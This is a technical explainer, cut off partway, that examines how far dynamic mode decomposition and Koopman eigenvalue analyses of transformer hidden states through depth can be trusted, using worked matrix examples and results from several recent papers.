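# How far to trust dynamic mode decomposition and Koopman analysis of transformer layers

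## What the method does and what it is used to claim

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is a numerical method for describing how a system changes. It takes successive measurements, finds the linear map that best carries each one to the next, and summarises that map by its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Koopman theory connects this linear summary to nonlinear systems. Engineers developed DMD for fluid flow. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups applied it to transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, by treating a network's layers as successive moments. They read the eigenvalues as evidence about how the network computes.

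### Layers as time steps

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result. The vector kept for each token, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. If h(l) is its value at layer l, then

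h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

The term h(l) on the right is the layer's input, which the skip connection carries unchanged to the output. The term f_l(h(l)) is the update the layer computes using attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which acts on each token separately. The subscript on f is important because each layer has its own weights and so applies a different function.

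The layer index l is called "time" because the formula resembles a step-by-step simulation. A program that simulates a moving particle takes the current position, works out a small displacement, adds it and repeats. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, start from this resemblance. They treat each layer transition as one step of a dynamical system and cite earlier work that views such networks as differential equations divided into steps. Fernando and Guitchounts cite studies that picture tokens as interacting particles that move through space as depth increases.

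Treating layers as time steps remains an analogy. Fernando and Guitchounts write that transformers "do not have inherent time-evolving dynamics like recurrent networks". A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, whereas a signal in an ordinary transformer passes through each layer once. The length of a time step is also a choice. Fernando and Guitchounts record the residual stream twice per layer, before attention and before the feed-forward network, and so get 64 steps from 32 layers.

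### The algorithm

The raw material of DMD is the snapshot pair: a state x and its successor y. For a transformer analysed through depth, x is the hidden state at one layer and y the hidden state at the next. Colbrook (2023), in *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, sets out the standard procedure. Put the M first members side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their successors, in the same order, as the columns of Y. If each state has d entries, both matrices have d rows and M columns. DMD looks for the d-by-d matrix A that makes the sum of squared errors in Y ≈ AX as small as possible, and the solution is

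A = Y X†.

Here X† is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals the ordinary inverse when X has one. Otherwise it gives the least-squares solution, or the one with the smallest norm if several fit equally well.

For a vector of 4,096 entries, A would have almost 17 million. Practitioners therefore rarely compute it. The workhorse version, exact DMD, goes through a smaller matrix:

1. Factor X by singular value decomposition, X ≈ U Σ Vᵀ, and keep only the r largest singular values. The columns of U are then r perpendicular directions in state space, the ones along which the snapshots are largest. Σ holds the size of the data along each direction, and V records how much of each direction every snapshot contains.
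2. Form the r-by-r matrix Ã = Uᵀ Y V Σ⁻¹, which describes the same step in these r coordinates.
3. Find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, Ã W = W Λ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues.
4. Carry the eigenvectors back to the full space: Φ = Y V Σ⁻¹ W.

The columns of Φ are the modes, each a direction in state space corresponding to one eigenvalue of the fitted operator. A mode is a spatial pattern of flow in a fluid and a direction in the residual stream in a transformer.

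Using the small matrix loses nothing as long as step 1 discards nothing. In that case A = Y V Σ⁻¹ Uᵀ, and so AΦ = Y V Σ⁻¹ (Uᵀ Y V Σ⁻¹) W = Y V Σ⁻¹ Ã W = ΦΛ. The modes are true eigenvectors of the large matrix, and the procedure finds all of its non-zero eigenvalues. If the truncation discards part of the data, the equality fails. The usual defence of truncation is that weak directions may hold mostly noise. Colbrook observes that people often choose r by rule of thumb, and that weak directions sometimes matter.

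The modes and eigenvalues give a forecast. The coefficients b = Φ† x(0) express the starting state as a combination of modes. The state after n steps is then x(n) ≈ Φ Λⁿ b, so each mode evolves independently, multiplied by its eigenvalue at every step.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose a system with two coordinates passes through the states (0, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 1). These three states make two snapshot pairs, so X has the columns (0, 4) and (2, 2), and Y has the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). The inverse of X has the rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0), so the matrix A = YX⁻¹ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5).

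A is triangular, so its eigenvalues stand on the diagonal: 1 and 0.5. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the mode (1, 0), which A leaves alone. The eigenvalue 0.5 belongs to the mode (1, −1), which A sends to (0.5, −0.5). The starting state (0, 4) equals 4·(1, 0) − 4·(1, −1), and therefore

x(n) = 4·(1, 0) − 4·0.5ⁿ·(1, −1).

At n = 1 and n = 2 this returns the observed states. At n = 3 it predicts (3.5, 0.5), and in the long run the state approaches (4, 0). Two eigenvalues, two directions and two coefficients describe the whole sequence, in which one component persists and the other halves at every step. When DMD works, it provides this kind of description, which is appealing for a network with thousands of dimensions.

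Truncation changes the result even in this small example. With r = 1, the method keeps one direction, roughly (0.23, 0.97), and gives a single eigenvalue near 0.64, although no component of the system shrinks by that factor.

### How people read eigenvalues

Each step multiplies the component along a mode by the eigenvalue λ, so after n steps the factor is λⁿ. The component decays if the modulus |λ| is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and keeps its size if it is exactly 1. Small departures from 1 compound over many steps. After 30 steps, a modulus of 0.9 leaves about 4 per cent of the component, while a modulus of 1.05 makes it more than four times as large. Plots of DMD results usually show the eigenvalues in the complex plane together with the unit circle, which separates decay from growth.

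The argument of λ, its angle in the complex plane, determines how far a component rotates at each step. With real-valued data, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair describes rotation in a plane. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.8 ± 0.4i, with modulus about 0.89 and argument about 26.6 degrees. A state under this matrix turns by 26.6 degrees at each step and completes a full turn in about 13.5 steps, by which point it has shrunk to 22 per cent of its original length. A negative real eigenvalue gives the largest possible rotation, a half-turn, so the component flips sign at every step.

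Kim and colleagues state the same rules but qualify them for networks. They fit a separate linear operator to each layer transition, using many inputs as the samples, so an eigenvalue's modulus indicates only that layer's local tendency to expand or contract.

### The Koopman operator and its dictionary

All of this requires the next state to be close to a linear function of the present one. For most systems of interest it is not. Koopman theory deals with the problem by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Let F be the rule that carries a state x to its successor, and let g be any function that assigns a number to a state, such as the pressure at one point in a fluid. The Koopman operator K takes g to the same function evaluated one step later:

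(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

K is linear for any F, because the later value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their later values. This linearity is exact and is not limited to small disturbances. However, K acts on a space of functions, which generally has infinitely many dimensions.

Sometimes a few functions are enough. The rule F(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, 0.75x₂ + x₁²) is nonlinear because of the square. One step turns the three functions x₁, x₂ and x₁² into 0.5x₁, 0.75x₂ + x₁² and 0.25x₁², each of which is a linear combination of the original three. On these functions, K is therefore a 3-by-3 matrix, with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The combination x₂ + 2x₁² is an eigenfunction, so every step multiplies its value by exactly 0.75, even when the state follows a curved path. Without x₁², no matrix acting on the other two functions can reproduce the rule.

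Extended DMD approximates K from data. The analyst picks a dictionary, which is a finite set of functions ψ₁, …, ψ_N of the state, and approximates K on their linear combinations. For real-valued functions, this requires two matrices of averages over the snapshot pairs. The entry G(j,k) is the average of ψ_j(x)·ψ_k(x), and the entry C(j,k) is the average of ψ_j(x)·ψ_k(y). The approximation is the matrix G⁻¹C, whose k-th column holds the coefficients of the combination of dictionary functions that best matches ψ_k one step later in the least-squares sense. Colbrook shows that if the dictionary contains only the r coordinates along the columns of U, this matrix is the transpose of Ã, so ordinary DMD is a special case of extended DMD. Colbrook also distinguishes a mode, which is a direction in the space of states, from a Koopman eigenfunction, which is a function on that space. The two come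 from the right and left eigenvectors of the fitted matrix.

Colbrook's test case for a richer dictionary is the undamped Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling without friction in a landscape with two valleys. The data are 1,000 random starting points, each followed for 50 steps, and the dictionary has up to 1,000 functions that fall off with distance from a chosen centre. Energy is constant in this system, so any function of the energy is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Extended DMD finds eigenfunctions of this kind, and their contour lines trace the system's orbits. The same computation does badly elsewhere in the complex plane, and most of its eigenvalues are spurious, meaning that they don't correspond to anything in the system's spectrum.

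### Origins, and what DMD does well

The theory is much older than the algorithm. Koopman introduced the operator in *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space* (1931) for the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics, and for decades it was used mainly in ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Mezić brought the operator to applied work in *Spectral Properties of Dynamical Systems, Model Reduction and Decompositions* (2005), using its spectrum to break up high-dimensional processes and look for smaller models of them.

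DMD first appeared in November 2008 in a conference talk by Schmid and Sesterhenn (2008), *Dynamic Mode Decomposition of numerical and experimental data*. A year later, Rowley, Mezić and colleagues (2009) showed in *Spectral analysis of nonlinear flows* that DMD can be regarded as an algorithm for finding Koopman modes. They applied it to a jet entering a crosswise stream and identified the dominant frequencies and the flow pattern associated with each. Schmid (2010) then published the full account under the same title as the talk, with four example flows, including the wake behind a flexible membrane and a jet passing between two cylinders. Schmid also describes the dynamics "within a spatial framework", with position in place of time, so the first full account of DMD already included ordering snapshots by something other than time.

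DMD works best on periodic flow, such as the wake behind a cylinder in a steady stream, where at moderate speed the cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides at regular intervals. Colbrook simulates such a wake on a grid of 160,000 points, fits a rank-47 DMD model to 120 snapshots covering about five periods, and tests the forecast on 880 further snapshots. The eigenvalues lie on the unit circle at evenly spaced angles, which correspond to the shedding frequency and its multiples. The mode with eigenvalue 1 is the time-averaged flow. The forecast stays close to the simulation, and its error grows only slowly outside the fitted window. Colbrook calls this the easiest of the review's three opening examples despite its large state space, because the flow has settled into a repeating cycle and its Koopman operator has a simple spectrum.

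### Claims about networks

Recent work on neural networks uses the same algorithm to support varied conclusions. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fit a pooled operator, one linear map for the transitions of all layers together, for each exam subject. They treat the space spanned by its strongest modes as a fingerprint of how a language model processes that subject. Kim and colleagues fit their per-layer operators before training begins and use the share of eigenvalues with modulus near 1 to forecast whether training will break down. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, study vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and interpret eigenvalues just inside the unit circle as weak contraction through depth. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, rank the words of an input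 by how far each one moves the hidden state along the leading modes. Their "time" runs from token to token at one chosen layer, not through depth.

The main results in all four papers rest on linear maps between hidden states, though Joshi and colleagues also use a variant that stacks several consecutive states. "Koopman" in this literature therefore usually means an operator approximated with the simplest dictionary. Koopman theory guarantees linearity for any F, but that guarantee does not extend to this approximation.

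### What the readings take for granted

An eigenvalue of 0.95 describes a fitted matrix, and an analyst has to make several further assumptions to conclude anything about the network from it.

DMD assumes an autonomous system, x(n+1) = F(x(n)), in which the same rule F governs every step. The power λⁿ is meaningful because the same operator acts n times. In a transformer, the layer map f_l changes with l. A single operator fitted across layers is therefore a compromise among different maps, while an operator fitted to one layer acts only once.

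The recorded state must also determine the next state. Attention makes this doubtful for any analysis that follows a single token. Two prompts can have almost the same last-token vector at layer l but clearly different ones at layer l+1, because their other tokens differ.

The two cases also differ in the amount of data. The cylinder wake repeats one motion five times within the fitted window. A single token passing through Qwen2.5-3B, one of the language models Kayal and Dashti analyse, yields 36 snapshot pairs in 2,048 dimensions, so the full matrix A has 4.2 million unknown entries.

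A dictionary is adequate if K maps it into itself, at least approximately, as in the example with x₁². Colbrook remarks that DMD papers often assume, sometimes wrongly, that such a finite dictionary exists and that K has a full basis of eigenvectors.

Finally, the usual interpretation of the eigenvalues has to be correct. An r-by-r matrix always has r eigenvalues, counted with repetitions, whether or not the system that produced the data has any. The chaotic Lorenz system, a three-variable model, has none apart from the trivial eigenvalue 1 that belongs to constant functions, yet DMD still returns a full set. Correct eigenvalues can also mislead. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate climbs from 0 towards 4 even though neither eigenvalue exceeds 1, which seems to rule out growth. The length of the state drops from 4 to 2.8 at the first step and then rises back towards 4. This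 happens because the two modes are not perpendicular. They cancel each other in the first coordinate at the start, and as one fades, it cancels less of the other.

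## Deciding whether depth can stand in for time

An analyst must first decide which snapshot pairs to fit together. Kayal and Dashti used a pooled operator, while Kim and colleagues used per-layer operators. In either case, raising an eigenvalue to the power n requires further argument.

### What a pooled operator estimates

A pooled operator is a compromise among the layers' different maps, and least squares determines which compromise. Suppose each layer l acts exactly linearly, as a matrix A_l, and let C_l be the average of xxᵀ over the states x that enter it. Minimising the total squared error over all layers gives

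A = (Σ A_l C_l)(Σ C_l)⁻¹.

The pooled operator is an average of the layers' own matrices, each weighted by C_l, which grows with the square of the length of the layer's state vectors. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that the residual stream's length grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers they analysed in GPT-2 small. The weight therefore grows by a factor of about 18. Unless the analyst rescales the states, the late layers largely determine the pooled operator.

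A pooled operator can fit badly even when every layer is exactly linear, because the layers may differ from one another. For example, let A₁ have the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let A₂ be its transpose, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). If the input states to both layers spread equally in all directions, the pooled operator is the average of the two, with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and it explains only 56 per cent of the variance at either layer.

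On Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti's pooled operator explains about 99 per cent of the variance in the transitions between layers 3 and 33, largely because of the skip connection. At the first transition, out of the token embeddings, it does slightly worse than predicting zero. It explains 35 and 48 per cent at the next two transitions, and 73 per cent at the last. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network concentrates its nonlinearity at its input and output. The two-layer example suggests that the outer layers may instead be close to linear but apply different linear maps from the middle ones. Fitting each outer transition separately would distinguish between these explanations. Kayal and Dashti also cite a finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues that adjacent layers' representations align almost perfectly under a linear map. Because that finding compares one pair of layers at a time, it supports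 linearity within each step but does not show whether the steps share an operator.

Dhor and Chen directly measured how much pooling increases error. They fitted operators to a small dictionary of functions of the state, with the attention output as a separate input, and compared errors on held-out transitions. They also measured how far the eigenvalues move from one layer to the next, in multiples of a noise floor, which is the difference between two fits of the same layer on separate halves of the data.

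| Model | Per-layer error | Pooled error | Increase from pooling | Median distance between adjacent layers' eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 | 65% | 3.2 × noise floor |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 | 28% | 12.0 × noise floor |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 | 19% | 6.1 × noise floor |

Dhor and Chen report penalties of 39, 22 and 16 per cent because they divide by the pooled error, whereas the table divides by the per-layer error. Under both measures, the layers differ by more than sampling noise can explain. Dhor and Chen call the pooled spectrum an artefact of pooling and fit each layer separately. The penalty is smallest in the largest model, but three models from three families are too few to establish a trend.

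### Why per-layer eigenvalues do not compose

Fitting each layer separately removes the averaging, but the eigenvalues of separate layers don't generally multiply to give the eigenvalues of their product. A₁ and A₂ are both triangular with 0.5 in each diagonal position, so 0.5 is the only eigenvalue of either. If eigenvalues multiplied across layers, the product's only eigenvalue would be 0.25. But the product A₂A₁ has the rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25), and its eigenvalues are about 4.49 and 0.014. In a 32-layer network that alternated the two, one direction would grow by a factor of about 27 billion, even though the per-layer eigenvalues suggest that everything decays.

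A₁ adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and A₂ adds twice the first to the second. When either matrix is repeated, the coordinate it uses soon shrinks toward zero, so the state eventually decays. When the two alternate, each layer adds to the coordinate that the next layer uses. Both matrices are non-normal, so their eigenvalues alone do not determine growth.

The product of all the eigenvalues, which equals the determinant, does multiply across layers. It is 0.25 for each layer and 0.0625, or 0.25 squared, for the pair. Individual eigenvalues multiply this way only under a further condition. The simplest such condition is that all layers share the same eigenvectors, so that each component keeps its own direction through the whole network. A transformer's architecture does not enforce shared eigenvectors.

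Pooling does not recover the true growth either. The averaged matrix has eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, whereas the true growth per layer is the square root of 4.49, about 2.12. If the states entering A₂ are the actual outputs of A₁, the weights C_l change and the pooled eigenvalues become 2.25 and −1.25. Analysts usually read a negative eigenvalue as a component that flips sign at every layer, but neither layer flips anything. The leading eigenvalue for the same two layers is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.25, depending only on how the analyst groups and weights the pairs.

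### What happens to DMD when the rule changes

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone applied DMD to transformers. In *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021), Brunton, Budišić, Kaiser and Kutz note that the theory behind DMD-style algorithms assumed autonomous dynamics, but practitioners applied the algorithms to time-varying systems anyway. Some tacitly assumed the variation was negligible. Others used a sliding window, running DMD separately on each short stretch of data so that the eigenvalues could change from one window to the next. Online DMD takes a similar approach, updating the fitted matrix as each snapshot arrives and usually giving older snapshot pairs less weight.

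*Koopman Operator Family Spectrum for Nonautonomous Systems* (Maćešić, Črnjarić-Žic and Mezić, 2017) replaces the single Koopman operator with a family of operators, each indexed by a start time and an end time, for systems whose rule changes with time. For a linear system, each operator's basic eigenvalues are those of the matrix that carries the state from the start to the end. In a network of linear layers, that matrix is the product of all the layer matrices in between. A claim about growth through depth therefore has to specify the starting and ending layers and be based on that product.

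Maćešić and colleagues' first example is a physical version of A₁ and A₂. An oscillator alternates between two frequencies, 2 and 1, switching after every unit of time. The eigenvalues in each phase are purely imaginary, so either phase alone would swing forever at constant amplitude. But the alternating system is unstable, and multiplying the two exact phase matrices shows that one component grows by a factor of about 1.81 over each full cycle. They found no sign of this instability when they plotted the eigenvalues of the phases, but the eigenvalues of the accumulated product showed it clearly.

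They then ran standard DMD on a moving window of snapshots from the same oscillator. It gave wrong eigenvalues at every switch, because when a window spans a switch, DMD fits one matrix to snapshot pairs that follow two different rules. These errors carried into the accumulated product.

Gradual change causes a less visible error. Maćešić and colleagues analysed a two-dimensional system that rotates at a rate ω(t) while growing at a rate σ(t), and derived what DMD returns from three successive snapshots. The estimated growth rate is

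σ + ω′/(2ω),

where ω′ is the rate at which ω changes, plus terms that vanish as the time step shrinks. The second term does not vanish. A system that merely speeds up its rotation appears to grow, however finely one samples it. In one of their tests the true growth rate is zero and the frequency is 2 + 0.5 cos(πt). By the formula, DMD should report a growth rate that swings between about −0.41 and 0.41, and their plots show such a swing. The rotation estimate has a matching error when the growth rate changes. In a system of two coupled oscillators, changes in one frequency also contaminated the eigenvalues of the other.

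To handle gradual change, they chose better functions of the state, replacing the two coordinates with the distance from the origin and the phase. One function then captured only growth and the other only rotation, so two snapshots were enough to estimate each rate, and the error disappeared. This approach requires knowing the form of the system in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

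How much of this applies to a transformer depends on how the operator is fitted. Fitting one operator to a single token's path through several layers mixes pairs that follow different rules, which causes the same error, and the analyst can't shorten the time step to reduce it. Fitting a separate operator to each layer avoids the error because thousands of prompts can pass through the same layer, so every pair in the fit obeys the same map. An experimenter with one recording of a changing flow doesn't have this option. The composition problem remains, and the accumulated product of the fitted matrices addresses it only as far as those matrices are accurate.

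Windowed spectra can also vary even when the rule is constant. Brunton and colleagues describe autonomous systems that travel from an unstable fixed point to a stable one. A well-tuned window gives different spectra near the two points, because a nonlinear rule has a different linear approximation in each region. Likewise, if the operators at layers 5 and 25 differ, the cause could be different weights, states that have moved to another part of the space, or both.

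### What the other tokens contribute

Attention makes a token's next state depend on other tokens, so even a single layer with fixed weights does not define a map from one token's state before the layer to its state after it. A fit to data from one token per prompt can therefore capture at most an average over contexts.

A short calculation shows which average. Let x be the token's state, u the output of attention for that token, and y the next state, and suppose that y = Ax + Bu. Some of u is predictable from x. Write u = Px + r, where P is the best linear prediction and r is the remainder, uncorrelated with x. Then

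y = (A + BP)x + Br,

and ordinary DMD, which leaves u out, returns A + BP. The matrices A and B come from the weights, but P depends on which prompts the analyst collected. In one dimension, take y = 0.9x + u. If u tends to equal 0.2x in one collection of texts, the fitted eigenvalue is 1.1. If it tends to equal −0.2x in another, the eigenvalue is 0.7. The same layer appears to expand in the first case and to contract in the second.

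Dhor and Chen deal with this by treating the attention output as an outside input to the fit, as engineers do with a machine's known control signal. Their operator A then describes the effect of the state with the attention output held fixed. They prove that, for a suitable dictionary, A equals the average over inputs of the maps that the separate inputs produce, provided the input is uncorrelated with the dictionary functions. But attention computes its output from the same residual stream, and the measurements do not support this condition. The strongest correlation between a combination of the dictionary functions and a combination of the attention outputs is 0.82 in GPT-2 small, 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.95 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

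The dependence is confined to a few directions, and overall the dictionary functions explain only 8, 22 and 16 per cent of the variance in the attention output. Even so, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the noise floor when Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part of the attention output before fitting. By the algebra above, removing it amounts to estimating A + BP instead of A. They present both versions and regard the choice as the sharpest open modelling question in their framework. A is the relevant matrix for studying what the feed-forward network and the skip connection do with a given state, and A + BP is the relevant one for predicting the next state on text like the sample. Anyone publishing an eigenvalue should state which matrix it belongs to and which texts were used to estimate it.

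Averaging over contexts can also produce eigenvalues that occur in no prompt. For example, if half of the prompts make a layer act as A₁ and the other half make it act as A₂, the averaged operator has eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5. *Koopman Operator Spectrum for Random Dynamical Systems* (2017) extends Koopman eigenvalues and eigenfunctions to systems that evolve partly at random. Repeating an averaged operator makes sense there if the randomness at each step is independent of earlier steps, but a prompt keeps the same surrounding text at every layer. Suppose that one kind of text doubles a component at each of two layers and another kind, equally common, halves it at each. The average factor per layer is 1.25, so applying it twice gives about 1.56, but the true average over two layers is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.13. The order of the layers cannot cause this error, because the example has only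 one dimension.

The full set of token vectors at one layer determines the set at the next, so recording all of them gives a complete state. For a 100-token prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, that state has 204,800 entries. Dhor and Chen mention this option but do not use it.

### Evidence that depth repeats itself

Layers with different weights can still compute nearly the same function. If training produced a group of such layers, a single operator for that group would be reasonable. The best evidence that this happens comes from Jacobs and colleagues, who studied vision transformers. In these models, the cosine similarity between a token's states at different layers is known to be high within a few contiguous groups of layers and lower between groups. Similar states do not prove similar computation, so they tried to rebuild trained networks out of repeated parts.

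In their test, an algorithm divided the layers into k contiguous blocks, chosen to keep similarity within each block high. For each block, the researchers trained one transformer layer and applied it as many times as the block had layers. They trained the rebuilt network to match the original's hidden state at every layer, so one that matched only the final output would score badly. They applied this to the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and measured how well a simple linear classifier could recognise images from the final states.

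With two blocks, covering layers 1–7 and 8–12, the rebuilt network reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, which is 96 per cent of the original network's 84.5 per cent. A third block raised that share to 98 per cent. In the conference version of the work, *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues report 94 per cent of the original accuracy for two blocks. Performance fell more on tasks that need detail at every point of the image. On a segmentation benchmark, the two-block network scored 39.6 and the original 47.5. With four blocks, the network scored 43.6, still below the 44.6 of a smaller DINOv2 model.

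Swapping layers in the original DINOv2 gave independent support. Replacing a layer with another from the same block largely preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different block made the model collapse. This experiment tests function directly and needs no trained substitute.

Two details limit how far the result supports using DMD. First, each repeated layer receives the index of the layer it should imitate and uses it to rescale its attention output, its feed-forward output and its final state. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, this makes the rebuilt network non-autonomous. Adding the index raised the accuracy of a three-block version from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent at an intermediate stage of their training recipe. They did not report results for the finished network without the index, so the 96 per cent figure is for a system whose rule changes at every step, though in a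 restricted way.

The second detail is that, in smaller experiments, the method reconstructed the hidden states of untrained networks better than those of trained ones. Removing the skip connections from an untrained network made reconstruction only slightly worse, so skip connections alone do not explain this result. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the block structure reflects both the architecture and something learned. So in other work on depth, a good fit by a repeated map is weak evidence of a learned loop unless the fit is worse for the untrained network.

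The repeated unit in these experiments is also a full transformer layer, which is nonlinear and acts on all tokens at once. For their DMD analysis, Jacobs and colleagues instead fitted a linear map to a much smaller state, the average of a group of tokens. Their appendix describes three groups: the class token, which gathers information about the whole image; the register tokens, which are extra tokens with no image patch of their own; and the patch tokens. At each layer, they scale the group's average to length 1. For each group, the L + 1 vectors from the input to layer L form one trajectory with L snapshot pairs, and a rank-10 fit gives one matrix for the whole trajectory. The formulas describe one image, but the appendix does not specify whether the plotted eigenvalues come from a single image, from states averaged over images or from some other combination.

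This fit produced the eigenvalues just inside the unit circle that Jacobs and colleagues read as weak contraction and take to support a block-recurrent flow. The eigenvalues lie close to the positive real axis, with those of the class token nearest to 1 and those of the patches spread over the widest range of angles. But the fit pools every transition, including those across block boundaries, and the swapping experiment showed that layers on the two sides of a boundary are not interchangeable. On this evidence, it would be more natural to fit a separate operator to each block. The two results may also come from different models, since the protocol for the dynamics experiments lists the larger DINOv2-Giant as the default, whereas the 96 per cent result is for the 12-layer model. The block-recurrence experiments are good evidence that depth is partly repetitive, but they lend little support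 to this spectrum.

### Networks that do apply one map repeatedly

In recurrent networks, the first assumption holds by construction. Naiman and Azencot (2021) applied a DMD variant to one such network in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*. The network read film reviews word by word and classified them as positive or negative, using 256 hidden units and the same weights at every word. They pooled the steps of 64 reviews, each padded to 1,000 positions, which gave almost 64,000 snapshot pairs in 256 dimensions. Four eigenvalues had a modulus above 0.99, which they interpreted as memory lasting roughly 800 words or more. Two of the corresponding directions responded to positive words and the other two to negative words.

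Pooling over steps is legitimate here, but the state is still incomplete because the next hidden state also depends on the next word, which Naiman and Azencot discard. They justify this by assuming that the text itself follows some unknown autonomous rule. By their count, fewer than 2 per cent of reviews reach 800 words, so in nearly all cases at least a fifth of the positions are empty padding. A network that repeatedly receives the same empty input may settle into a constant state, which produces eigenvalues near 1 regardless of what the network has retained from the review.

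Naiman and Azencot write the recurrent network as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)) and remark that attention models and residual networks have the same form, which is how the method came to look applicable to depth. When t counts the layers of an ordinary network, the remark is true only if the input x(t) includes the layer's weights, or at least its index. Discarding the input therefore removes the differences between layers.

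Looped transformers are a closer match. They pass the states of all tokens through the same layer or group of layers several times. If the state is the full set of token vectors and the time step is one complete loop, the system is autonomous for a given prompt, unless the model also receives the loop number as input. An analyst could first test whether a DMD procedure can recover a repeated computation on such a model, since it does apply the same map repeatedly.

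### Testing the choice on a given network

To check whether a pooled operator is defensible, an analyst can hold out layers as well as prompts. Holding out only prompts is too lenient, because an operator fitted to every layer has already averaged over the layers used in the test. The analyst can fit A to some of the transitions, use it to predict the others on new prompts, and compare its error with that of an operator fitted directly to each held-out transition. Holding out every second layer tests whether neighbouring layers are alike, and holding out the second half of the network tests the stronger claim behind a spectrum "of depth". In the example of A₁ and A₂, with inputs spread equally in all directions, an operator fitted to the first layer predicts the second with a squared error of 1.78 times the total variance, which is worse than predicting zero.

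A fuller version fits an operator to each transition and tests each operator on every transition, giving a table of errors with one row per operator and one column per transition. If a block of layers repeats the same step, the errors within that block should be nearly as low as those on the diagonal. Fitting the same transition twice, on separate halves of the prompts, shows how much of any difference is noise.

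Comparing predictions in this way is safer than comparing eigenvalues. A₁ and A₂ have identical eigenvalues, so comparing their spectra would not distinguish the two layers. We can test whether per-layer eigenvalues compose by multiplying the fitted matrices in order and comparing the eigenvalues of the product with the products of the per-layer eigenvalues. If they disagree, we cannot use the separate spectra to infer growth over several layers.

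When the operators fitted to two layers differ, say layers 5 and 9, one can look for the reason by running layer 5 on the states that normally enter layer 9 and fitting an operator to the result. This is possible because each layer of a network can be run separately. If the new operator resembles layer 9's own, the two layers act alike on those states, and the original difference came from where the states lay. If it does not, the layers themselves differ.

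The remaining check is for change points. Maćešić and colleagues found that the fitting error of a moving window jumps whenever the rule switches, and they used these jumps to locate the switches. They then avoided fitting across the switches, which recovered the correct eigenvalues in their noise-free examples with abrupt switches. In a transformer, one can extend a group of consecutive transitions one layer at a time until a shared operator begins to fail. Kayal and Dashti's error profile already suggests breaks after the first few layers and before the last, and they propose separate operators for blocks of layers as a next step. Boundaries found on one set of prompts should be tested on another set and compared with randomly placed boundaries. In a smaller experiment, Jacobs and colleagues compared their chosen boundaries with ten random contiguous divisions, and the chosen ones often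 gave accuracy more than one standard deviation better.

Splitting depth into blocks makes a fixed rule within each block more plausible, but it leaves fewer steps for each fit. In the three-block division of the 12-layer DINOv2, the last block covers two layers, so each token provides only two snapshot pairs for fitting that block's operator.

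## Counting the data: few layers and thousands of dimensions

A single token in Qwen2.5-3B gives only 36 snapshot pairs in 2,048 dimensions. With so few pairs in so many dimensions, DMD fits almost any data perfectly, so we learn nothing about the network from a perfect fit. The resulting eigenvalues can still look like those of a real system.

### Why one prompt always fits

Suppose the 36 input states, which form the columns of X, are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. In 2,048 dimensions this is nearly always true. The pseudoinverse is then X† = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, so X†X is the identity matrix, and the fitted operator A = YX† satisfies

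AX = YX†X = Y.

This holds for any values of the successor states Y. If they were random numbers, DMD would return a different A and still fit them with zero error.

Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) prove in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that A fits the data exactly if and only if X and Y are linearly consistent, regardless of how the pairs arose. Linear consistency means that every set of coefficients c with Xc = 0 also gives Yc = 0. For example, identical inputs must have identical outputs. The condition always holds when the columns of X are linearly independent, because then only c = 0 gives Xc = 0.

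Predicting many layers ahead does not validate the model when the test uses the prompt used to fit A. Since A maps each state exactly to the next, Aⁿ maps the first state exactly to the state n layers later, so the rollout error is also zero. *Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2019) proves a similar exact-reconstruction property for all three common variants of the algorithm. Eigenpair residuals, a later test for spurious eigenvalues, are also zero when there are too few pairs of states.

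Truncation weakens the effect but does not remove it. A rank-r fit to M pairs of pure noise still explains about r/M of the variance. A 12-layer network has 12 transitions, so a rank-10 fit would explain about 83 per cent of the variance even if its layer states were random vectors.

### The spectrum of pure noise

The eigenvalues of such a fit follow from a small calculation. Let x(0), …, x(36) be the states of one token, and write the last as the best combination of the others:

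x(36) ≈ c₀x(0) + c₁x(1) + … + c₃₅x(35).

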